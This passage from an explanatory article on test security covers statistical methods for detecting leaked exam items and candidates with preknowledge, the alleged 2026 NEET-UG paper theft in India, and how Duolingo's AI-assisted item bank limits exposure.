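No single batch comes near a $z$ of 3, but the sum passes the limit at the eighth batch. *Item Parameter Estimation and Item Fit Analysis* describes a version that checks whether an item is becoming both easier and less discriminating. A leak should have both effects, because weak candidates who know the answer do as well on the item as strong ones.

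Any such method requires an expected number of right answers. In an adaptive test, the agency usually calculates this from candidates' ability estimates. But knowing many leaked items inflates a candidate's ability estimate, so the agency expects more right answers from that candidate and the leak is harder to detect. The agency can instead compare recent candidates with earlier ones who took the same item, provided the two groups are equally able and the item had not yet leaked when the earlier group took it. The second condition would be hard to meet with the radiology recalls. After 15 years of sharing, a question may have been circulating since its first use, in which case it would never suddenly become easier.

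### Response times and recent answers

Choe, Zhang and Chang (2017), in *Sequential Detection of Compromised Items Using Response Times in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, also monitored how quickly candidates answered, because someone who already knows a question should answer it faster and be right more often.

Their method focuses on an item's most recent answers. Suppose an item leaks after 160 answers, and the agency checks it after 200. The 40 answers given after the leak make up a fifth of the full 200 but four-fifths of the last 50. If the leak raises the share of right answers from 50% to 65%, the expected $z$ is 0.8 for all 200 and 1.7 for the last 50.

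Choe and colleagues tested this in simulations with a pool of 500 items and an exposure cap of 0.20. They made a random quarter of the items leak, each after 40 to 100 uses. A simulated candidate who knew a leaked item answered it correctly 99.9% of the time, in 8.5 seconds on average. Monitoring right answers and response times together caught more leaked items and raised fewer false alarms than monitoring right answers alone.

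Combining the two kinds of evidence in one test worked better than requiring each to be conclusive by itself. Flagging an item when one kind was conclusive and the other at least pointed the same way also worked well. *Detecting Compromised Items With Response Times Using a Bayesian Change-Point Approach* (2024), which uses a different statistical method, also reports that response times made detection faster and more accurate.

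Even an accurate detection method can produce many false alarms when few items have leaked. In an example from Choe and colleagues, 5.5% of items have leaked, and the method flags 90% of those and 5% of the secure items. In a pool of 1,000 items, it would flag about 50 of the 55 leaked items and 47 of the 945 secure ones, so about half of the flags would be wrong.

### Deciding for the whole pool at once

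*Item Quality Control in Educational Testing* (Chen, Lee and Li, 2020) describes a method that lets an agency limit the expected share of leaked items left in its pool. After each test date, the method calculates the probability that each item has changed. It then ranks the items by that probability and keeps as many of the lowest-ranked as it can while their average probability stays below a limit such as 1%. It flags the rest for review.

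Suppose five items have probabilities of being compromised of 0.2%, 0.4%, 1%, 3% and 60%. The first three average about 0.5%, so the method keeps them. Adding the fourth would raise the average to 1.15%, so the method flags both the fourth and the fifth, although the fourth is 97% likely to be fine.

In simulations by Chen, Lee and Li, each test date used 50 items from a pool of 500. When leaks had only a weak effect on the monitoring statistic, the method eventually flagged about 10 items per date, and about 80% of those hadn't leaked. An agency that removed every flagged item, as the simulation did, would discard around 400 good items over 50 dates. The researchers expect test developers to review flagged items before removing any, which takes staff time but keeps most of the good ones.

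The results were better in a simulation closer to a real test, with 1,001 to 3,000 candidates per date and each leak reaching 5% to 10% of them. When the method was given information on how often items leak and how many candidates each leak reaches, it typically raised no false alarms. That information is usually unavailable. Without it, up to 73% of the flagged items were typically false alarms, but the method flagged fewer than seven items per date.

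The model assumes that items leak independently, but a review course may release hundreds at once. Chen, Lee and Li name this as a weakness.

### Identifying candidates who knew the questions

An agency can compare how a candidate does on old and new items. Suppose someone gets 54 of 60 old items right but only 20 of 40 new ones, and the two sets are equally hard. That is 90% against 50%, and 74% overall:

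$$z=\frac{0.90-0.50}{\sqrt{0.74\times0.26\times\left(\frac{1}{60}+\frac{1}{40}\right)}}\approx4.5$$

An honest candidate would show a gap this large about four times in a million. This calculation assumes that the two sets are equally hard for that candidate. New items may cover a topic that the candidate's school hasn't started to teach, or contain flaws that the agency would normally find in a tryout. If the new items have leaked too, a cheat does well on both sets and the gap shrinks. In simulations of one such method, it still worked when 15% of the supposedly secure items had leaked, but not when 30% had.

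Response times provide separate evidence. In an experiment with 93 psychology students at the University of Virginia, two groups spent 20 minutes studying 12 of the 25 questions on an old GRE mathematics test before taking it. One group got the questions with the answers marked, and the other got only the questions. A third group studied nothing.

| | No questions | Questions only | Questions and answers |
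|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 33 | 30 | 30 |
| Average score on the 12 leaked questions | 7.7 | 8.6 | 11.3 |
| Average score on the 13 other questions | 6.9 | 7.1 | 7.4 |
| Average seconds per leaked question | 77 | 33 | 20 |
| Average seconds per other question | 98 | 104 | 124 |

Participants who had only the questions gained less than one point on average, but they answered the leaked questions in less than half the usual time. Response times could therefore reveal prior access that barely showed in their scores.

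The researchers compared the time taken for each correct answer with the times for correct answers to the same question by participants who had no advance access. They compared wrong answers in the same way. This helps to distinguish preknowledge from hasty guessing, which is fast but mostly wrong. On one question, comparison participants who answered correctly took about 55 seconds. A correct answer in 15 seconds would have been about three standard deviations faster on a logarithmic scale.

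A clustering program used these comparisons to correctly sort 24 of the 25 questions into leaked and secure, and 68 of the 70 participants with complete data into those with and without advance access. But nearly two-thirds of the participants had seen questions in advance, far more than an agency would expect in most exams, and they had no reason to hide this advance access by waiting before they answered.

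The method also needed a comparison group that had not seen any of the questions beforehand. It found 521 unusually fast responses when the researchers compared everyone with that group, but only 57 when they used all 93 participants as the comparison, because fast responses then looked normal. An agency can use data from the first day of a new form, before anyone has had time to pass questions on, unless the form leaked before it was used. First-day data would have come too late for the radiology questions, which had already circulated for years.

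Real exams have produced far fewer suspects. Qian et al. (2016) analyzed response times on licensing exams and, on one exam, flagged two of 111 items and two of 1,172 candidates. Either there was little preknowledge or the method missed some of it, and we can't tell which from the data. They also warn that looking only for unexpected correct answers usually misses many cheaters and flags many honest candidates.

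### Similar answers and planted questions

Candidates who learned from the same list may also make the same mistakes. Suppose two candidates get the same 20 four-option questions wrong. If they worked independently and the three wrong options were equally tempting, they would choose the same wrong answer about 7 times, so 18 matches would be extremely unlikely. But some wrong answers attract far more people than others, so the agency has to allow for more matches by chance.

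Similarity tests require candidates to have many questions in common. Candidates who take the same fixed form do, but in the evenly used 400-item pool from the GRE example, two candidates share only about four of their 40 questions. False positives are also a problem in large exams. With 20,000 candidates there are about 200 million pairs, so a test that wrongly flags one pair in a million would flag about 200 pairs by chance.

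If the agency finds a leaked answer key, it can use the key's mistakes to help detect candidates who had it. Harvesters often work out the answers themselves and get some wrong. The agency scores every candidate with both the real key and the leaked one, and looks for people who do significantly better with the leaked key.

An agency can also create such mistakes on purpose by adding easy, unscored questions to its files and recording a wrong answer as correct for each. Honest candidates mostly get these questions right, but a candidate who has memorized the stolen key gives the wrong answer.

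Suppose there are ten planted questions, and an honest candidate has a 2% chance of choosing the false answer to each. The chance that an honest candidate matches the false key at least five times is less than one in a million, so that many matches is strong evidence that someone used a stolen file. This method doesn't detect people who studied questions others had remembered and worked out the correct answers themselves, as many of the candidates in these licensing cases may have done.

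### How many flagged candidates are honest

The quality of a statistical accusation depends on how common cheating is. Suppose 20,000 people take an exam, 1% have preknowledge, and the test catches 60% of those. It will flag 120 of the 200 cheats. The number of honest people it also flags depends on its false-positive rate:

| False-positive rate | Cheats flagged | Honest candidates flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
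|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 120 | 20 | 86% |
| 1% | 120 | 198 | 38% |

Suppose 1% of 20,000 candidates saw the questions beforehand, and a detection method flags 60% of them along with 1% of the honest candidates. It would flag 120 cheats and 198 honest people, so most of those flagged would be innocent. If 10% of candidates had seen the questions, the same method would flag 1,200 cheats and 180 honest people, and 87% of the flags would be correct.

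A second check also helps, if it is independent of the first. Suppose the agency examines the 318 people flagged at the 1% rate with a test that confirms 80% of the real cheats and wrongly confirms 5% of the others. About 96 cheats and 10 honest candidates remain flagged, so 91% of those flags are correct. The tests must be independent because a gifted candidate who is quick and often right could fail both if both rely on response times.

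A suspicion of cheating is more likely to be correct in a group where cheating is common, which may help to explain why the Federation singled out four countries. But if 200 of 1,000 graduates had preknowledge, a ban on the whole group would stop all 200 and also exclude the 800 honest graduates. Individual tests with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly flag only about eight honest graduates, but would catch only 120 of the cheats.

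### What boards and courts accepted as proof

The emails showed who had sent questions to Arora, so ABIM didn't have to infer it from exam results. The law firm Abrams Fensterman still objected to the procedure, complaining in *ABIM Commences Process of Revoking Board Certifications* that doctors in New York were receiving letters about their punishment before they had been given any due process.

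The Federation of State Boards of Physical Therapy (FSBPT) says it can bar someone from the exam on only a "reasonable suspicion" that they have shared or asked for information about a question, and the exclusion can last until a full investigation clears them. When candidates shared questions from its practice exam, FSBPT also said it wouldn't accept ignorance of the rules, or of where the material came from, as an excuse.

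This approach protects the exam during an investigation, but any delay harms a candidate who may be innocent. Offering the candidate a new form with questions nobody has seen would be less harmful. Someone with real ability could then pass without having to prove how they had prepared.

The judge decided the Georgia case on the licensing board's powers and procedures, without testing the Federation's evidence. A restriction based on sound forensic analysis can therefore still fail in court.

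Legal action worked better against Arora, who collected the questions. He settled on 10 June 2010, about five months after ABIM announced its lawsuit. The settlement gave ABIM a permanent court order that bars him and his company from copying, distributing or selling its questions and from encouraging others to collect them. ETS had won a similar promise from Kaplan in 1998. Such an order can close down a known supplier, but it doesn't change what doctors have already learned from the questions, and ABIM still had to replace the hundreds it had withdrawn.

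## India's 2026 medical entrance exam: questions stolen before use

Doctors who shared recalled questions could help later candidates only because the boards reused the questions. An agency can prevent this by writing new questions for every sitting. India's National Testing Agency (NTA) does this with NEET-UG, the entrance exam for undergraduate medical courses. Once a year, about 2.2 million people answer the same 180 questions on paper at the same time, and afterwards the questions are useless to cheats. With so many candidates, even a paper that cost $1 million, as one SAT form reportedly did, would come to about 45 cents per person.

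In 2026, however, thieves allegedly got hold of the questions before the exam, and the NTA had to cancel it for everyone.

### How the questions allegedly got out

Candidates took the exam on 3 May 2026. After allegations of a leak, the NTA cancelled it on 12 May and held a new one on 21 June. The Central Bureau of Investigation (CBI), India's federal investigative agency, made its first arrests on 13 May. It traces the leak to three subject experts working for the NTA, one each in chemistry, physics and biology. According to The New Indian Express' *NEET-UG paper leak case* (2026), the NTA had given the accused sets of questions to translate, translate back as a check, and proofread. The experts could therefore see the questions as part of their work.

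Hindustan Times' *Delhi court orders framing of charges against 14 accused in NEET-UG* (2026) reports the CBI's allegation that the chemistry expert then copied 135 questions, with their answer options, onto small slips of paper in the NTA's confidential section and hid the slips as he left. The CBI says nobody searched experts on their way in or out. He allegedly also memorized some of the simpler questions and wrote them down at his hotel. The physics expert allegedly made notes at her accommodation. The biology expert allegedly identified the textbook chapters and paragraphs that matched the questions, so her customers would have known what to study without seeing the questions.

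A NEET paper has 45 chemistry questions, so 135 would fill three papers. This suggests the chemistry expert handled the live paper and two alternatives, in which case switching to a spare before the exam might not have helped. Investigators say the phone of a man who runs a chemistry coaching centre held 136 handwritten questions, 111 of which matched the NTA's master sets. If those 111 came from the same 135, they would cover an average of 37 of the 45 chemistry questions in each of the three papers.

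The coaching-centre owner allegedly paid about 500,000 rupees (roughly $5,000) for the chemistry questions. Middlemen then passed material on over Telegram and WhatsApp and in printed sets. One of the accused ran a tea stall outside a coaching centre in Pune. He allegedly overheard two candidates discussing their preparation and offered them the paper for 450,000 rupees.

### The political fallout and the trial

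At least 20 students reportedly took their own lives amid the stress of the leak and the retake, according to CNA's *As India seeks to prevent exam paper leaks, what can it learn*. Student protests lasted 36 days and ended on 25 July, when the education minister, Dharmendra Pradhan, resigned. The next day Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced a task force on exam reform, led by Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of Infosys and the architect of India's digital identity system.

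The CBI charged 13 people on 28 July and a fourteenth, the tea seller, on 14 October. All 14 pleaded not guilty on 21 November (Outlook India, *NEET-UG 2026 Leak Case Moves To Trial As Delhi Court Frames Charges*, 2026). By 27 November the court was recording prosecution evidence and at least two of the accused had applied for bail (Republic World, *NEET UG Paper Leak Case*, 2026).

The account of the slips, the hotel notes and the payments is therefore still the prosecution's case. The judge has observed that confidential material circulated across the country well before the exam, but he has not yet decided whether any of the accused is guilty. The CBI has charged no government official or NTA office-bearer. However, the court treated the three experts as public servants because of their work for the NTA, according to Live Hindustan's *एनटीए से जुड़े तीन चेहरे भी आरोपी*.

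### Why limits on reuse can't stop this kind of theft

Exposure caps, rotation and retirement only help once candidates have begun to see the questions, but these questions leaked before the first session. The NTA already used each paper only once, which is the strictest possible retirement rule.

Statistical detection would also have been difficult, because it needs either earlier results for the same questions or some questions known to be secure. The NEET questions were new, and the alleged theft covered all three subjects. Even a test with a false-positive rate of 1% would have wrongly flagged about 22,000 honest candidates. Cancelling the whole exam punished everyone, but the NTA probably had no reliable way to identify the buyers.

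An unused paper depends on custody, meaning control over who can see, copy or carry it between the question setter and the exam hall. Sai Krishna, a cybersecurity researcher, listed the people involved for CNA: setters, moderators, printers, transport contractors, storage staff, district officials and exam centres. One dishonest person at any stage can be enough. NEET had 5,432 centres in 2026, and if each had a one-in-10,000 chance of leaking the paper early, the chance of at least one leak would be

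$$1-0.9999^{5432}\approx 42\%$$

Krishna said almost all major Indian exam leaks had come from insiders in printing, transport or exam centres. The 2026 theft allegedly happened at an earlier stage, where one of the main reforms India had considered would offer less protection. After a NEET leak in 2024, a government committee recommended sending encrypted papers to the centres and printing them there. Encryption would keep printers and drivers from reading the paper, but not translators, who need to read it to do their work.

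The 2024 committee made 101 recommendations, and 27 were still pending in July 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Nilekani panel's mandate largely overlaps Radhakrishnan committee's NTA reform report* (2026).

Searching the experts might have turned up the slips, but not questions they had memorized. China and South Korea try to prevent such leaks by isolating the people who write their university entrance exams until the exam is over. Hindustan Times' *Nilekani suggests AI-made exams* says Chinese setters work in secure facilities with no phones except a monitored landline. Accredited printers, some of them in prisons, produce the papers, and opening a storage room takes at least three people with different keys. If the NTA had isolated its experts, including the translators, the hotel notes couldn't have been used before the exam. But an agency can isolate people only briefly, so this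 wouldn't work for those who write questions all year for a permanent bank.

### A hacker's claim in Australia and 400 unpublished SAT questions

On 11 November 2026, during the final school exams in the Australian state of Victoria, a hacker defaced the exam authority's website. The hacker claimed to have downloaded that year's Victorian Certificate of Education papers through security flaws at a printing company and sold them to hundreds of students. The authority said it had no evidence that anyone had accessed the papers, and the exams continued.

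Information Age's *Hacked VCE exams allegedly sold to students* (2026) found no advertisements for the papers that predated the hacker's announcement, and no users of the main student forum on Reddit had confirmed buying one. Matt Warren, who directs a cybersecurity centre at RMIT University, thought the sales story was a bluff. He asked how anyone could sell papers to hundreds of teenagers without someone reposting them. His argument is persuasive against large-scale sales, but it doesn't rule out a few private ones. In 2024, the same exam authority accidentally leaked some exam questions in sample cover sheets it put online.

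The theft of SAT questions in 2016 is better documented. That August, Reuters revealed that someone with access to material for upcoming exams had given it about 400 unpublished questions from the redesigned SAT. That was enough for about two and a half forms of the new test, which had 154 questions. Gewertz (2016), in *Former College Board SAT Designer Drawn Into FBI Probe*, reports that the FBI searched the home of a former College Board official later that month. He had helped design the new test and then publicly criticized it, but the search doesn't establish that he was the source. The College Board pretests its questions and stores them for later exams, so unlike the NTA it had to protect them for a long time before their first scored use.

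### Several dates, last-minute papers and computers

R. Subrahmanyam, a former head of India's education ministry, proposed in July 2026 that NEET be held on several dates, with different papers of equal difficulty. The NTA's director general had estimated in May that a computerized NEET would need about 20 shifts. If each shift had its own paper, one stolen paper would affect about 110,000 candidates, or 5% of the total. This protection would disappear if the same experts translated all 20 papers. The chemistry expert allegedly copied three papers' worth of questions.

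Using several papers also makes scores harder to compare, so they have to be adjusted, which Indian officials call normalisation. Hindustan Times' *NEET-UG 2027 may remain in pen-and-paper mode* (2026) lists normalisation among the main obstacles, because a single mark can decide who gets a place at a government medical college. Reusing anchor questions in every shift would help, but people from the first shift could pass them on to the last. The NTA could do without anchors by assigning candidates to shifts at random, but candidates would then have to accept whatever date they got.

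Nilekani wants to remove the fixed paper. *Nilekani panel explores last-minute question papers to prevent exam leaks* (Mukherjee, 2026) quotes him as arguing that a question paper creates "an economic incentive for that to be sold". He would build a massive bank of questions and generate each day's paper at the last minute, possibly with AI. DNA's *AI-generated question papers for NEET?* (2026) points out that he didn't comment on whether the bank itself could leak.

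His task force is considering a "secure question vault" that experts would fill throughout the year. EdexLive's *Nilekani-led exam reform panel to submit recommendations January 2027* (2026) reports that experts would check and translate the questions before storing them. Some people would therefore still see each question before the exam, and the vault's security would depend on how many questions each person could see.

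Having AI write the questions on the morning of the exam would remove those people and their checks. Praveen Garimella, of the technology institute IIIT Hyderabad, warns in EdexLive's *AI for the last-minute question paper* that this could produce factual errors and ambiguous answer options. He would use AI to help build the question bank and have professors review every question over several months.

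The task force also wants to move major exams to computers. "Computer-based testing by itself doesn't solve the integrity problem, it just relocates it," Wally Dalrymple, the chief security officer of ETS, told CNA. ETS learned this with the GRE, when candidates memorized questions and posted them online. In the NEET case, an expert who could copy questions from paper could also have copied them from a screen. Computers make it practical to give each candidate different questions, but they also create new systems for outsiders to attack. India's central school board recently admitted vulnerabilities in its online marking platform, after first saying that only a test site was affected (DNA (2026)).

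Three days after the cancellation, Pradhan announced that NEET would be computerized from 2027. By November, officials considered a full change unlikely before 2028 because of the scoring problem and a shortage of computer centres. The task force has until 27 January 2027 to report, though Nilekani said in November that he would deliver it in December (The New Indian Express' *Nandan Nilekani-led panel to submit report on exam reforms in December* (2026)).

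### One paper compared with a pool of 9,000 questions

Suppose the NTA had a pool of 9,000 questions and a computer drew 180 of them at random for each candidate. If $k$ of the $n$ questions in the pool leak, a buyer who learns them all can expect to recognize a share $k/n$ of the test:

| Questions leaked | Share of the test known in advance, one fixed paper of 180 | Share known in advance, evenly used pool of 9,000 |
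|---|---|---|
| 45 | 25% | 0.5% |
| 180 | 100% | 2% |
| 1,800 | – | 20% |
| 9,000 | – | 100% |

A leak of 180 questions therefore reveals everything on the fixed paper, but only 3.6 questions on average on a test drawn from the pool. Fewer than one buyer in 200 would recognize ten or more. NEET awards four marks for a right answer, so 3.6 questions are worth about 14 of the 720 marks. That could still decide who gets a place, but few people would pay 450,000 rupees for it.

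These figures assume that the thief can reach only part of the pool. An expert who checks all the chemistry questions would see a quarter of the pool, or 2,250 questions, and could in principle sell the whole chemistry section. Copying that many onto slips would take far longer than copying 135, and customers would have to learn them all. A hacker who downloaded the entire pool wouldn't need to copy anything by hand, but customers would still have to learn the questions. The NTA would also lose most of the protection if it drew one paper from the pool on the morning of the exam and gave it to everyone. Thieves who stole questions before the draw would gain little, but anyone who saw the drawn paper could again leak the whole test.

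A large pool also makes reuse a problem again. With 2.2 million candidates answering 180 questions each, about 44,000 people would see each question in the first year. If 5,000 candidates each remembered nine questions and shared them, they would recover more than 99% of the pool.

Replacing all 9,000 questions, or 50 papers' worth, every year would cost about $53 million, or $24 per candidate, at the SAT's estimated cost of $5,900 per question. Indian questions probably cost much less to write, particularly if the agency skips the tryouts. Without tryouts, though, the agency would know less about whether one candidate's 180 questions were harder than another's.

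## The Duolingo English Test: a large bank that is constantly replaced

A pool of 9,000 questions would have made the alleged NEET theft much less profitable, but replacing the questions every year at the SAT's estimated cost would have been expensive. Duolingo, the US company behind the language-learning app, uses AI models to draft new questions for its English test, which many universities accept as proof that an applicant knows enough English.

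Candidates take the Duolingo English Test at home, at any time, and finish in about an hour. *Duolingo English Test*, the company's technical manual (Naismith, Cardwell and colleagues, 2025), reports 467,174 certified tests in the year to June 2025. Because the test is always available, the company can't rely on fixed test dates to make remembered questions worthless. But if the bank is large, a stolen list covers little of the next candidate's test, and if the company keeps replacing items, the list soon goes out of date, so it may not be worth buying.

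### How fast a bank has to change

Suppose harvesters remember $q$ items a month, counting repeats, and the agency replaces $v$ randomly chosen items a month with new ones. If the harvesters already know a share $c$ of an evenly used bank, they learn $q(1-c)$ further items each month, and the agency removes $vc$ of the items they know. The share stops growing when these two numbers are equal, which gives

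$$c=\frac{q}{q+v}$$

If 100 harvesters a month each remember ten items, $q$ is 1,000:

| New items per month | Share of the bank that harvesters know in the long run |
|---|---|
| 100 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 50% |
| 5,000 | 17% |
| 20,000 | 5% |

The formula doesn't include the size of the bank, but size determines how quickly the harvesters approach the share the formula predicts. With 1,000 new items a month, harvesters who start from nothing know a quarter of a 10,000-item bank after about three and a half months. With 100,000 items, that takes nearly three years. A larger bank also gives customers more to learn, since half of a 100,000-item bank is 50,000 items.

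The agency does better if it always removes the oldest items, which have had the most time to leak. With 1,000 new items a month, the harvesters would then know 37% of the bank in the long run instead of 50%.

### How Duolingo makes its items

*Analytics for Quality Assurance for Item Pools (AQuAP)*, by the Duolingo researchers von Davier, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes most of the process. Language specialists design a type of item and write its specifications, and an AI model generates items from them. Software then screens the items for length, grammar and spelling. An expert reviews each one, edits or discards the weak ones, and has the facts checked. Other reviewers look for content that would be unfair or upsetting to some candidates. Duolingo tries out the items that pass, estimates their difficulty and discrimination, and adds the good ones to the bank.

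Once the specifications are ready, Duolingo can generate hundreds or thousands of items in a short time, according to Naismith and colleagues, but people then have to review them. After the quality review, two or three reviewers judge each item for fairness, so an item that reaches the bank has been read at least three times. At five minutes per reading, reading 1,000 items three times would take 250 hours. Reviewing items is far less work than writing them from scratch, but it limits how fast the bank can change.

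Like the NEET translators, these reviewers see items before any candidate does, so the damage one of them could do depends on how many items that person handles.

After an item goes live, Duolingo's staff monitor its difficulty, response times and exposure rate. They meet every week to review the figures and investigate anything unusual.

### Effective bank size

Von Davier and colleagues measure the bank separately for each type of item. With $n$ items of a type in the bank and $L$ in each session, the *effective bank size* is

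$$\text{EBS}=\frac{n}{L}$$

This is one divided by the mean exposure rate. They recommend a minimum of 20 for high-stakes tests, which corresponds to a mean rate of 5%, and consider a bank robust if its value is above 50.

They describe the EBS as the number of complete sessions the bank can supply before an item repeats, but the software chooses from the whole bank for every candidate, so items can repeat from the second session on. The description would be true if the software used every item once before reusing any. With an EBS of 20 and even use, two candidates share 5% of their items on average.

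A Duolingo session has roughly 43 to 55 items, so at the recommended minimum EBS, two candidates would share two or three items. Naismith and colleagues claim that any two sessions are unlikely to share even one. Every item type would need an EBS of at least 60 to 80 to bring the chance of a shared item below one half, even if all items were used equally often. Nydick and Lockwood (2024), in *An Overview of Duolingo English Test Administration and Scoring*, claim only that very few items overlap.

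The same EBS can also require very different numbers of items. An EBS of 20 requires 360 items for a vocabulary task with 18 items per session, but only 40 for a reading task with two. The long writing task at the end of the test has one prompt, so it would need only 20. Sixty harvesters who each remember their prompt would recover about 95% of those 20, and a customer could prepare an essay for every recovered prompt. A minimum EBS of 20 seems much too low for tasks like this.

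To get one figure for the whole test, von Davier and colleagues average the EBS across item types, weighted by testing time. A large bank of one type can therefore make the average look robust even when the bank of another is small. If two types take equal time and have an EBS of 100 and 4, the average is 52, although two candidates share a quarter of their items of the second type. The company also tracks each type separately and can speed up production where the bank is small.

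### Correcting for uneven use

The EBS assumes that the software uses all items equally often. To correct for uneven use, von Davier and colleagues multiply it by *effective bank use* (EBU), a number between 0 and 1. If $p_i$ is item $i$'s share of all the times the software shows an item of that type, then

$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i\ln p_i,\qquad \text{EBU}=\frac{e^{H}}{n},\qquad \text{AEBS}=\text{EBS}\times\text{EBU}$$

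$H$ is the entropy of the item shares, which is highest when all items are used equally, and AEBS is the *adjusted effective bank size*. In their example, an EBS of 40 and an EBU of 0.25 give an AEBS of 10. For instance, a bank of 800 items would have these values if each session used 20 items and the software chose only from the same 200, using each equally often. Its EBS would be twice the recommended minimum, but its AEBS would be only half that minimum.

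This correction reduces the EBS less than one based on test overlap would. In the unevenly used 400-item pool from the GRE example, 100 common items filled 30 of the 40 places in a typical test. That pool has an EBS of 10 and an EBU of 0.58, so its AEBS is 5.8. But an evenly used pool with the same 23% overlap would have an EBS of only 4.3. An agency that wants to know how much one candidate can tell another should therefore calculate the overlap too.

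Averages can also hide individual items that appear too often, so von Davier and colleagues add two maximums. If $P(A_i)$ is the exposure rate of item $i$ and $P(A_i\mid g)$ is its rate among candidates in ability group $g$, these are

$$\text{maximum exposure}=\max_i P(A_i),\qquad \text{maximum conditional exposure}=\max_{i,g}P(A_i\mid g)$$

They call a ceiling of about 0.20 on maximum exposure common for high-stakes tests. The conditional maximum identifies items that are rare overall but shown to most candidates at a certain ability level, which the original Sympson-Hetter method did not prevent. The share of items that appear less than 3% as often as they would if all items were used equally shows how much of the bank is barely used.

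Duolingo estimates these figures by simulation before any significant change to the bank. Its monitoring dashboard shows the weighted EBS, but staff still calculate the AEBS and the other corrected measures separately.

### Using new items before their difficulty is known

A bank that changes quickly always contains many items with few answers. The US military collected at least 1,200 answers to each new item before using it for scoring. Duolingo's researchers want to skip this slow stage with a method called *S2A3*, which puts new items straight into the scored test and collects data on them there.

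It starts from a prediction, which for a vocabulary item is based on features such as how common the word is and how a language model represents its meaning. SPICE, the company's calibration software, combines these features with candidates' answers. *A Scalable Parametric Item Calibration Engine (SPICE) for Explanatory IRT* (2026) reports that a typical cycle uses tens of millions of answers. For each item, SPICE produces a range of plausible values for difficulty and discrimination, which is wide for a new item and narrows as answers come in.

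During a test, the software repeats these steps for each item it shows:

1. For every eligible item $j$, draw one set of plausible values at random from the item's range.
2. Calculate how much information $r_j$ the item would give about this candidate if those values were correct.
3. Choose an item at random, with probability

$$p_j\propto w_j\,r_j^{\beta}$$

4. Update the candidate's ability estimate from the answer.

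The random draw in the first step is called Thompson sampling. The software will sometimes draw a very high discrimination for a new item, which makes the item look informative, so the software shows it and collects an answer that narrows the range.

The exponent $\beta$ controls how strongly selection favors informative items. Suppose only two items are eligible, with information 0.4 and 0.2 and equal weights. With $\beta=0$, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. The more informative item's chance rises to 67% with $\beta=1$ and 89% with $\beta=3$. Lowering the weight $w_j$ makes item $j$ less likely to be chosen. If the more informative item's weight is 0.25 and the other's is 1, its chance with $\beta=3$ falls from 89% to 67%. Duolingo finds the weights and the exponent by simulation before the test goes live.

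The updating step uses *soft scoring*, which gives less influence to items whose properties are uncertain. Suppose an item has a discrimination of 2 and a difficulty known to be exactly 0. A candidate of ability 1 answers it correctly 88% of the time and a candidate of ability −1 only 12% of the time, so the stronger candidate is 7.4 times as likely to get it right. Now suppose the difficulty is equally likely to be −1 or 1. The chances then average 74% and 26%, so the stronger candidate is only 2.9 times as likely to get it right, and a correct answer changes the ability estimate less.

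Soft scoring protects candidates from items that Duolingo hasn't measured well, but it doesn't protect scores when an item leaks after Duolingo has measured it well.

### What the simulation found

*S2A3* reports a simulation of 100,000 sessions, each with 27 vocabulary items. In 18 of them, the candidate has five seconds to decide whether a word is real or made up. In the other nine, the candidate has 20 seconds to complete a word in a passage.

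The highest exposure rates, 1.09% to 1.24%, were slightly above the 1% target, but the maximum within any ability group stayed below 6%, well under the 10% target. The adjusted bank size was 294 to 302 out of a possible 595, so uneven use reduced the bank's effective size by about half.

They also compared the method with a version that used a single best estimate for each item and no Thompson sampling. These are the correlations between the simulated candidates' estimated and true abilities:

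| Scoring | Method | Real or made-up words | Completing a word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each kind separately | S2A3 | 0.831 | 0.886 |
| Each kind separately | Single best estimates | 0.830 | 0.889 |
| Both kinds together | S2A3 | 0.884 | 0.902 |
| Both kinds together | Single best estimates | 0.884 | 0.903 |

Learning about new items during the scored test therefore hardly reduced accuracy. Scoring both kinds together helped because people who do well on one usually do well on the other. But both versions used the same exposure control, so the comparison doesn't measure how much exposure control reduced accuracy.

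The exposure figures are hard to interpret. If the bank held 595 word-completion items and each session used nine, the average item would appear in 1.5% of sessions, which is more than the reported maximum. The 595 may instead count sets of items, each large enough for one session, as the EBS does. Or each exposure rate may be an item's share of all the times the software showed items of its kind. In that case, the most used item appeared in about 10% to 22% of sessions, depending on its kind, and some items were shown to more than half of the candidates in an ability group.

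Sharpnack, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *BanditCAT and AutoIRT*, counted exposure in this second way when they tested an earlier method on Duolingo's free practice test in early 2023. Real people took these tests, though with less at stake. Converted to shares of sessions, their results were:

| | Real or made-up words | Completing a word |
|---|---|---|
| Items in the bank | 3,290 | 585 |
| Items per session | 18 | 9 |
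| EBS | 183 | 65 |
| Average exposure rate | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Highest exposure rate | 10–13% | 9–10% |

Both banks had an EBS well above 50, yet the most used word appeared about 20 times as often as the average one. Sharpnack and colleagues warn that these figures don't describe the certified test. If an item had appeared in 10% of the certified tests in the year to June 2025, about 47,000 people would have seen it, or about 3,900 if Duolingo had removed it after a month.

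The 2026 simulation drew the items' true properties from the same model that the software used to choose and score them, so the model was correct by design. No simulated candidate knew any items in advance. The results show that the method can spread use across the items in a bank with little loss of accuracy, but the simulation didn't test how well it would work against harvesters.

The method may also improve security, though the simulation didn't test this. A leaked item usually becomes less discriminating, so it should look less informative when SPICE next recalibrates the bank, and the software should choose it less often. Until the recalibration, the software would keep using the old estimates.

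### When new items resemble old ones

Machine generation can produce *item clones*, variants of one item that differ only in details such as names or numbers. If seeing one variant helps a candidate answer the others, the bank is less secure than its size suggests.

Suppose a bank of 10,000 items consists of 500 families of 20 variants each, and every session uses ten items from ten different families. If 100 harvesters each remember half of their items, they recover about 5% of the bank. They also recover at least one variant from 63% of the families. A customer's advantage then depends on how often knowing one variant is enough to answer another:

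| How often knowing one variant is enough to answer another | Share of the test the customer can answer from the list |
|---|---|
| Never | 5% |
| 20% of the time | 17% |
| Always | 63% |

Replacing old variants with new ones from the same families wouldn't help much either. An item should count as new in the replacement formula only if a customer can't answer it from an older variant.

The benefit of seeing a variant probably differs between tasks. Learning that one made-up word is fake does little to help a test taker judge the next, so Duolingo's shortest items may be fairly safe. A customer who has seen a reading passage may have an advantage on new questions about it, and one who has memorized an essay could adapt it to a similar prompt. An agency could measure the benefit by running an experiment like the University of Virginia's but letting some participants study variants of the test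 questions instead of the questions themselves.

The tasks with the greatest risk are also harder to produce in bulk. A reading passage needs more checking than a single word. *S2A3* currently handles only items with right or wrong answers, so it would need further development to work for speaking tasks.

### Outside evidence on the test

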